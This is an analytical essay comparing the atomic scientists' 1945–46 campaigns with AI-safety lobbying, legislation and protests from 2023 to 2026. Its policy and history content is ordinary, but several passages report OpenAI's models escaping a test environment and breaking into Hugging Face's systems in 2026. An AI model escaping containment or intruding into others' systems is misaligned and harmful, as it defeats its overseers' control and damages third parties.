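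Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 makes it harder to credit the scientists with the final decision. Roosevelt had approved the faster research two months before the attack, but the war with Japan probably explains much of the money that followed. On 18 December officials gave Lawrence $400,000 for his work on separating uranium, more than sixty times the government's first payment.

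The scientists took ten weeks to reach the president and more than two years to get a decision, so the claim that persuading elites takes months is true only of gaining access to them.

### Trying to prevent a surprise attack on Japan

Germany's defeat in the spring of 1945 removed the danger that had led many of the scientists to work on the bomb. Roosevelt died in April, so Szilard could no longer reach the president through Sachs. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to show it to the new president, Harry Truman.

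On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory about the recommendation the next day. A group there, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, responded with a report finished on 11 June, so its members were trying to reverse advice the committee had already given.

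*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect America's lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an international agreement required. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. For readers who thought no agreement was possible, it argued that the United States should still delay the start of the arms race by keeping the bomb secret while it built up a stockpile. The report expected other countries to take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

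The report reached Washington on 12 June, according to La radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Committee members had already discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb, and rejected the idea. They feared that the bomb might not work or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. On 21 June the committee sided with its panel. Because eminent scientists disagreed, officials could reject Franck's advice and still say they were following the experts.

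Szilard then tried to reach Truman with a petition dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. He and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms "made public in detail", and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard's first draft had opposed any use of the bomb.

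General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition's route from Szilard to Compton, then to the Army officer Kenneth Nichols, then to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The military had issued the attack order on 25 July, and an American plane dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, twenty days after the date on the petition.

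Better access might not have changed the result. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China publicly set out terms for Japan's surrender, which Japan rejected. The terms did not mention the atomic bomb and left the emperor's future unclear, so Szilard could have objected that they lacked the detail he had asked for. But Truman could have claimed that he had largely met the petition's main condition.

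Secrecy also limited how many scientists could sign. Many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, and military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. Signing could harm a scientist's career. Few signers were able to continue weapons work after the war, and many could not get security clearance, though others chose to leave.

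Secrecy also ruled out any appeal to the public. Franck's group thought Americans might oppose using the bomb if they understood it, since polls showed public opposition to using poison gas on Japan. That is doubtful, because most of the atomic scientists themselves supported the bombings at first, according to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021).

### The campaign for civilian control

Hiroshima was a trigger event that made the scientists famous and let them speak publicly about a subject that had been secret. They soon had a bill to fight, the Army-backed May–Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October 1945. It would have put atomic energy under a commission of civilian and military members, and people who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison.

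Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to the bill. They wanted civilian and international control of atomic weapons, and argued that secrecy would damage science. The Army had unintentionally helped them organise by bringing so many researchers together in a few large laboratories. Scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those in Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Scientists at Los Alamos were still divided in mid-October, partly out of loyalty to Oppenheimer, who supported the bill. By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

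The scientists appealed to the public at the same time. TIME's *The Atomic Age* describes them writing to Congress and complaining to the press while a House committee, "flooded" with their protests, began overhauling the bill. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, less than eight weeks after it was introduced.

Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer all found the May–Johnson bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their opposition had helped to defeat the Franck Report in June, but the bill failed that autumn despite their support. The main difference was that their junior colleagues could now speak to reporters and senators, and Groves could not delay their letters. Public attention gave politicians a reason to meet scientists they might otherwise have ignored, and in those meetings the scientists raised specific objections to a complicated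 bill.

But the scientists were also lucky to have an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who wanted an issue of his own. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) calls the scientists "a formidable lobby" but describes McMahon seizing the chance to make his name. Without an ambitious senator to write an alternative, the scientists might have stopped the Army's bill and got nothing in its place.

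McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December. Truman wrote in his *Letter to Senator McMahon* that he wanted Congress to act "with utmost speed", but the bill took seven months to become law. Groves testified against it, and a spying case in February strengthened the demand for secrecy. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946. The House wanted a military member on the commission but gave way in negotiations, according to TIME. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. Opponents had stopped the earlier bill in weeks, as in the campaigns against the piracy bills and the AI moratorium, but replacing it took another eight months.

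The scientists' campaign was not a mass movement like the later nuclear freeze campaign. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which atomic scientists founded in November 1945, had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In *Our History*, FAS takes credit for helping to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It may deserve some, but it was still forming when Truman abandoned the May–Johnson bill, so the informal network between the laboratories must have done most of the early work.

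The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, to manage both military and peaceful uses of atomic energy. But late changes added harsh punishments for revealing atomic secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. While Truman was president, the commission kept custody of almost all the weapons. The commission survived, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military gained custody of nearly every weapon. The Act already let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces, so Congress did not have to repeal anything.

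### The failure of international control

The scientists' more ambitious goal was international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked.

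The Act needed the support of only Congress and the president, but international control also needed Stalin's consent. Franck and his colleagues had written that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement. American scientists could do little to build that trust, even if they persuaded many senators. The freeze campaign had the same problem almost forty years later.

### Why urging restraint was harder

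When Einstein's letter produced only $6,000, supporters of a bomb programme such as Lawrence, Oliphant and Bush could press the case again over the next two years. Opponents of a surprise attack had a few weeks to make their case before the bomb was ready, and they could not try again after the Army dropped it.

Roosevelt could also start small. He approved a committee, then some experiments, then a larger research effort, and he could have stopped at each point without losing much. Truman risked more by holding back. A demonstration would have used up one of very few bombs, and postponing the attack might have prolonged the war. Franck's group also expected people to complain that taxpayers deserved a return on the money already spent.

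Fear of a rival also strengthened the case for building the bomb. The scientists needed to show only that Germany might be close to having one, though the German programme had made little progress by the end of the war. Lasting restraint would have required confidence that the Soviet Union would hold back too. AI researchers who sign open letters calling for a pause face a similar difficulty with rival developers.

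The campaign for civilian control succeeded partly because it sought to limit the Army's power rather than the production of bombs. The new commission could go on making them, so Truman and Congress could agree to civilian control without giving up the weapon.

One group's experience can't prove that restraint is always harder to win. In 1939 Szilard was helped by Einstein's reputation and Sachs's friendship with the president, but in 1945 he had to go through Groves, who disliked him. Franck's group also began work only after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation. A report a year earlier would have had more time to circulate. But fear of a German bomb would still have been strong, and officials would have had even less reason to promise not to use their own.

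## Expert persuasion on AI policy since 2023

Experts who warned about AI in 2023 seemed to get a much faster response than the atomic scientists, who waited more than two years for Roosevelt's decision. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit on its dangers. But three years later, neither country has a national law that limits how companies develop the most powerful systems, and Biden's order is no longer in force.

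### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Event | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause | 22 March 2023 | Under 4 months | None |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | 6 months | None |
| Companies' commitments at the White House | 21 July 2023 | Under 8 months | None |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | Binding, but any president could revoke it |
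| Bletchley summit and UK institute | 1–2 November 2023 | 11 months | None |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. The signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

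The May statement was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, collected the signatures, including those of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers. The statement named no policy, so company heads could sign it without committing to any action.

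In July seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to let outside experts test their models before release and to guard the models against theft. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, which federal regulation still doesn't.

Biden's order went further, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their safety tests. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models.

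### Who persuaded whom in 2023

The public record shows who met whom, but much less about who changed whose mind. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Eleven weeks later, their companies were among the seven that made the July commitments. Officials must have done some of the persuading, since the companies were the ones that made promises.

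In Britain the experts' influence is easier to see. On 29 March Sunak's government published a policy paper that favoured leaving AI to existing regulators. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account mentioned "existential threats". About two weeks later he announced the summit. The meeting and the statement on extinction risk are the most likely reasons for the change of emphasis, though Sunak also had an interest in Britain leading on something. His government continued to favour relying on existing regulators over new legislation.

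Transformer credits safety advocates working inside government with several results, including the transparency rules in Biden's order and the British institute's recruitment of experts from leading AI companies. Biden also had other sources of concern. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

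Experts had been giving similar warnings for years before politicians responded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016 (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The executive order came seven years after that and eleven months after ChatGPT's release. In the winter of 2022–23, ministers and their voters could now try the technology themselves, though the arguments had not greatly improved. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Its release was a trigger event that no campaigner had planned, as Hiroshima had been for the atomic scientists. Without it, the same experts would probably have had far fewer meetings with heads of government.

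### What survived

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted just under fifteen months, about four months longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to the signing. Because the reporting duty depended on presidential authority, the next president could end it by signing an order of his own.

Companies can withdraw their pledges just as easily. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy pledging to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge 29 months later, in February 2026, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An outsider who had persuaded Anthropic to make the original pledge could not have enforced it.

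The UK institute has lasted longer. It has served three prime ministers and survived a change of governing party in 2024. Its American counterpart, which Biden's administration set up in the same week, survives under a new name on about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A body with staff and a budget is harder to abolish than an order, and ministers of both British parties have found the UK institute useful. It has also been easy to tolerate because it can't stop a company from releasing a model. In late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to work with it and offering them its expertise.

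The institute has since begun to persuade politicians itself. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". It added that no reliable evidence showed current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). On 28 November Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two days later he told a committee of MPs about the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

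Burnham also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for the compact, including that people can step in when AI goes wrong and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The G20 leaders' summit is due in November 2027, four years after the Bletchley summit, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

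Prime Minister Burnham already had other reasons to listen when he received the institute's advice. A cyberattack had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July.

### The promises of 2026

In 2026, American AI policy began to resemble that of 2023 again, this time after more alarming events. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The same month, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei then published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and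 Serafino, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September and describes it as a call for the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) points out that these endorsements made it hard to dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. But none of the three men had taken on an obligation he could not drop later. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also raise antitrust problems, so lawyers were soon publishing advice on it.

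On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems;
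- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the rest.

The accord is voluntary. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who checks it and how. The text says the measures could later become law (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also made the July 2023 commitments. In the 38 months between the two agreements, the White House moved from promises of outside testing to promises of outside auditing.

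On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord met officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord will have changed what they do within about four months, which is quick, but it has no penalty for a company that misses them.

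Anthropic has also reported a voluntary delay. On 30 November, nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Only Anthropic can say how long the model would otherwise have taken, but a delay that has already happened is better evidence of restraint than a promise.

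Amodei does not think such steps are enough, and is himself trying to persuade legislators. In June, just after Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for checking models before release, Amodei wanted testing to be mandatory and proposed that the government treat AI models much as it treats aircraft. He complained that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His November essay proposed letting the government block unsafe models, and suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

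Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most fields or could overpower humanity. The bills would also pause the training of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both went to committees and neither has become law.

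People also disagree about whether companies can raise one another's standards by example. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to build superintelligence faster. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Both effects could be real, and a practice that spreads through recruitment can disappear if a company stops needing to impress recruits.

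### ControlAI's briefings of legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, ran the best-documented test of direct persuasion. It started without contacts in Parliament, set out to brief British legislators one by one, and asked each to support a public statement. The statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

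Leticia García Martínez, who led the meetings, held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. About three-quarters were with members of the Commons or Lords and their teams, and the rest were with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls early advisers telling her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues and recruitment sped up.

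| Date | Legislators briefed or meetings held | UK supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 briefed | About 1 in 3 of those met |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |
| August 2026 | Over 400 legislators briefed, in four countries | Over 125 |

The May 2025 figure comes from ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and the August figure comes from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The number of British supporters had hardly changed since May 2026, which is inconsistent with accelerating growth, though "over 125" may be an outdated figure.

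The fullest assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranks it among the fastest and cheapest. About three ControlAI staff worked on Parliament, and nearly half of the unconvinced politicians they met went on to sign. The two authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft.

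Their ranking depends on what one counts. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses. ControlAI therefore gained the support of about 47 MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons. This took seventeen months counting from December 2024, as they do, or twenty counting from García Martínez's first briefings. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. ControlAI's result may still be more impressive, because the People's Pledge had rich, well-connected leaders and a much more familiar cause. But the Big Ask campaign helped to win Britain's 2008 climate law in three and a half years, and ControlAI has not yet won a law.

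In addition to the campaign's private briefings, ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with only five to ten signatures. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs more willing to meet her. If each of the 160 meetings had been with someone new and unconvinced, a success rate of about 48.5 per cent would account for some 78 signatures, leaving 47 that came some other way. Colleagues and constituents must have done a fair amount of the persuading.

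The larger difficulty is that few of these supporters decide government policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The group briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026. Advocates who win over one set of officials may have to start again with the next, as Szilard found after Roosevelt's death.

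The briefings have led to legislative proposals. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch", which is much the same power.

On 8 September, two years after García Martínez's first briefings, Sobel introduced a bill ControlAI had written to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by evading or disabling the human authorities in charge (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence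 ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was set for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

Burnham, whose principles contain no prohibition, made his announcement less than three months after ControlAI's bill. The bill may still have put pressure on him, as may a summer in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers, but nobody outside Downing Street can say which mattered more.

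### From a commitment to a binding rule

Britain shows how long the gap between a promise and legislation can be. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models. After more than two years in office under two prime ministers, it has not introduced a bill. Counting from ChatGPT's release, persuading the party to make the promise took less time than that.

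The European Union did pass a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies helped get testing and transparency requirements into it. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, so parts of the law will not apply until more than six years after the Commission proposed it.

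California was quicker. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He signed it 28 months after the statement on extinction risk and about 19 months after a state senator introduced the vetoed bill. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, but he now considers these disclosure rules insufficient.

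These state laws exist partly because the Senate removed the AI moratorium in July 2025. Once they take effect, developers must comply even if a chief executive changes his mind. But it is too early to know whether the laws will last, and the Trump administration is still trying to weaken them.

A federal law would be harder to pass. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but he expects Trump to veto any strong one. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so at least eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Legislators could instead put weaker measures into bills that Trump can't easily veto. The draft FRONTIER Act,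 for example, would now make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans vote to override him, a stronger federal law will have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029, more than five years after Biden signed his order.

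## Public campaigns to slow AI since 2023

In February 2026 the volunteer group PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. ControlAI later had a similar problem in Britain, where legislators' support did not win over the government. Da Rui and Fournes were writing an appeal for donations, and politicians sometimes ask for public support as a polite way of saying no. But if Bricmont meant it, briefings alone will not be enough, and campaigners will also need to build support among voters.

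By late 2026, campaigners could bring a few hundred people to a march about advanced AI. Opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, had meanwhile won about forty local votes in a single day.

### From a few dozen marchers to a few hundred

PauseAI began in 2023 and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. With that money it built groups in more than 15 countries and a following that da Rui and Fournes put in the thousands. It uses marches mainly to show politicians how many voters care.

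PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. It held the next one, on 28 February 2026, with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set up Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, much as Extinction Rebellion wanted an assembly on climate policy. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 marchers at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" and called it the largest protest ever on AI. PauseAI's British branch marched through London again in November, and Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of marchers.

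A separate group, Stop the AI Race, organises the marches in San Francisco. Its leader is Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. The group asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers in March 2026, according to Financial Express (2026). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

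Financial Express reported that about 400 people joined the group's next march, on 11 July, and Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* reported about 350. The San Francisco Chronicle counted just over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Attendance had doubled in under four months by the highest count but hardly grown by the lowest. Some members then began protesting outside Anthropic's headquarters every day, but Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) found no sign of the companies slowing down.

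On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about thirty people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York and about three times as many outside the company's San Francisco headquarters (El Badil, *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم*, 2026). Some in San Francisco carried signs calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Africanews, *US*, 2026). The protests were on a Thursday, when most people work, so the smaller crowds don't prove that interest had fallen since July.

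| Date | Place | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at the peak, or 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred, or nearly 200 | Transformer; Trazzi |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, about 350, or about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle; Rote Fahne News; Financial Express |
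| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 90 | El Badil |
| 19 November 2026 | New York | About 30 | El Badil |

### How long steady growth would take

AI campaigners drew 300 people to a march in London in February 2026. Their marches would have to double in size about 11.7 times to reach a million people, about the size of the freeze campaign's New York rally. That would take 5.9 years, until early 2032, if they doubled every six months, or 2.9 years, until early 2029, if they doubled every three months.

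Attendance at the first two London marches fits the faster rate better. If "a few dozen" means 40, attendance grew seven and a half times in about eight months, doubling every two and three-quarter months. But Pull the Plug had just joined, and when the first crowd is that small, one new partner can account for most of the growth. The November march suggests a slower rate. If attendance had kept doubling every three months, about 2,400 people would have come. Doubling every six months would have produced about 850, which a reporter might still call "hundreds".

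Movements rarely grow at a steady rate. Steady doubling assumes that each participant keeps bringing in new people at the same pace, which roughly describes how the small marches recruited. A speaker at the March protest in San Francisco writes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that virtually everyone there knew someone else who was going, despite the organisers' work on flyers. Recruitment through friends slows once people run out of friends who agree with them. It can also speed up suddenly when alarming news breaks or a large organisation joins in.

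### The Hugging Face break-in as a trigger event

The news in the summer of 2026 was alarming, especially the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the break-in became public the week after the July march in San Francisco, so the march can't have been a response to it.

PauseAI's recruitment figures do show an effect. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in, which implies about 50 a week before it. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That week 681 people signed up, nearly fourteen times the weekly rate before the break-in. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits these figures to the Guardian, which could only have got them from PauseAI.

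By this measure the break-in was a modest trigger event, and Coxon's resignation brought in far more people. The effects of the two are hard to separate. Coxon's warning probably frightened people more because they had spent the summer reading about AI agents that had escaped control. A 28-year-old London bartender who joined Pull the Plug had worried first about the break-in and then about the resignation.

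The new volunteers did not produce large crowds. PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by then, so even the record week averaged about 40 sign-ups per country. Two months later, its London march still drew only hundreds of people. The break-in moved fewer people to act than the Parkland shooting did, possibly because it harmed companies' computer systems, while the shooting killed children.

Some newly alarmed people joined Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members by October and favours direct action. In one protest, members unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner at a hotel and shouted until staff threw them out. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, called such tactics "extremely counterproductive" because they let AI companies portray all campaigners as criminals. PauseAI has already had to deal with being associated with a crime. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco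 house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

### What established coalitions can do

The "No Kings" protests against President Trump show that a large crowd can form quickly, without years of doubling. The organisers estimated that more than 5 million people took part in June 2025, about five months after Trump returned to office (WYSU, 2025). A group of 300 people that doubled every three months would need fourteen doublings, or three and a half years, to reach 5 million.

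The second round, that October, was at least as large. Peoples Dispatch's *7 million took to the streets across United States for “No Kings”* (2025) puts turnout at 7 million. *Environmental Equity, Conflict, & Justice*, from CECE, a research centre at American University, cites early estimates of over 5 million people at almost 3,000 events. Nobody can check such totals exactly, but New York's police department reported more than 100,000 protesters in the city. Millions marched again in March 2026, according to NPR (2026).

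The No Kings organisers could do this because much of their network already existed. Indivisible, one of the main groups behind the protests, dates from Trump's first term, so it had years to find members and local leaders. AI campaigners would do the equivalent by persuading organisations of that size to adopt their cause.

Irreplaceable, a group that wants to "Freeze AI Now", tried to do this with a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including Stop the AI Race and older organisations that most people would not associate with AI, such as National Nurses United, Women's March and Public Citizen. The list does not include Indivisible or 50501, which both called the October No Kings protests.

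Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to a France 24 report cited in UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. In Massachusetts, organisers expected students from at least seven universities to walk out, including Harvard and MIT (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). On the day, Boston 25 News (2026) reported that "some students" had walked out at colleges such as Northeastern. Denver7 covered walkouts at three places in Colorado. Neither station gave crowd sizes, and nobody seems to have published a national total.

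If each of 50 cities had drawn 200 to 400 people, as San Francisco did in July, total turnout would have been 10,000 to 20,000. If each had matched the average No Kings event in October 2025, about 1,700 people on the lower estimate, the total would have been about 85,000. The real number was probably near 10,000 or lower, because local reporters usually mention a crowd of thousands. Even a few thousand people would be a big increase on July, but politicians could easily overlook them if they were spread over 50 cities.

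The partners also brought their own demands. In Denver the organiser called for a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres, and in Boston the president of the state teachers' union asked for "Schools, not screens". A rally planned for OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September had a similar mix of causes. KALW's *'CloseAI* (2026) interviewed Trazzi alongside organisers of tenants, technology workers and climate activists. The protesters wanted OpenAI to stop working for the military and the immigration authorities. Leicht warns that other causes will capture an AI safety movement in this way. He may be right, though most of these people would probably not have joined a protest about extinction risk alone.

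Irreplaceable told its supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". It did not mention that the missile treaty came five and a half years after the rally, and after a change of Soviet leader. The walkout has had no visible effect on federal policy so far. About thirty people gathered outside Nasdaq a month after the walkout, and a freeze on AI was one of several demands on their banners.

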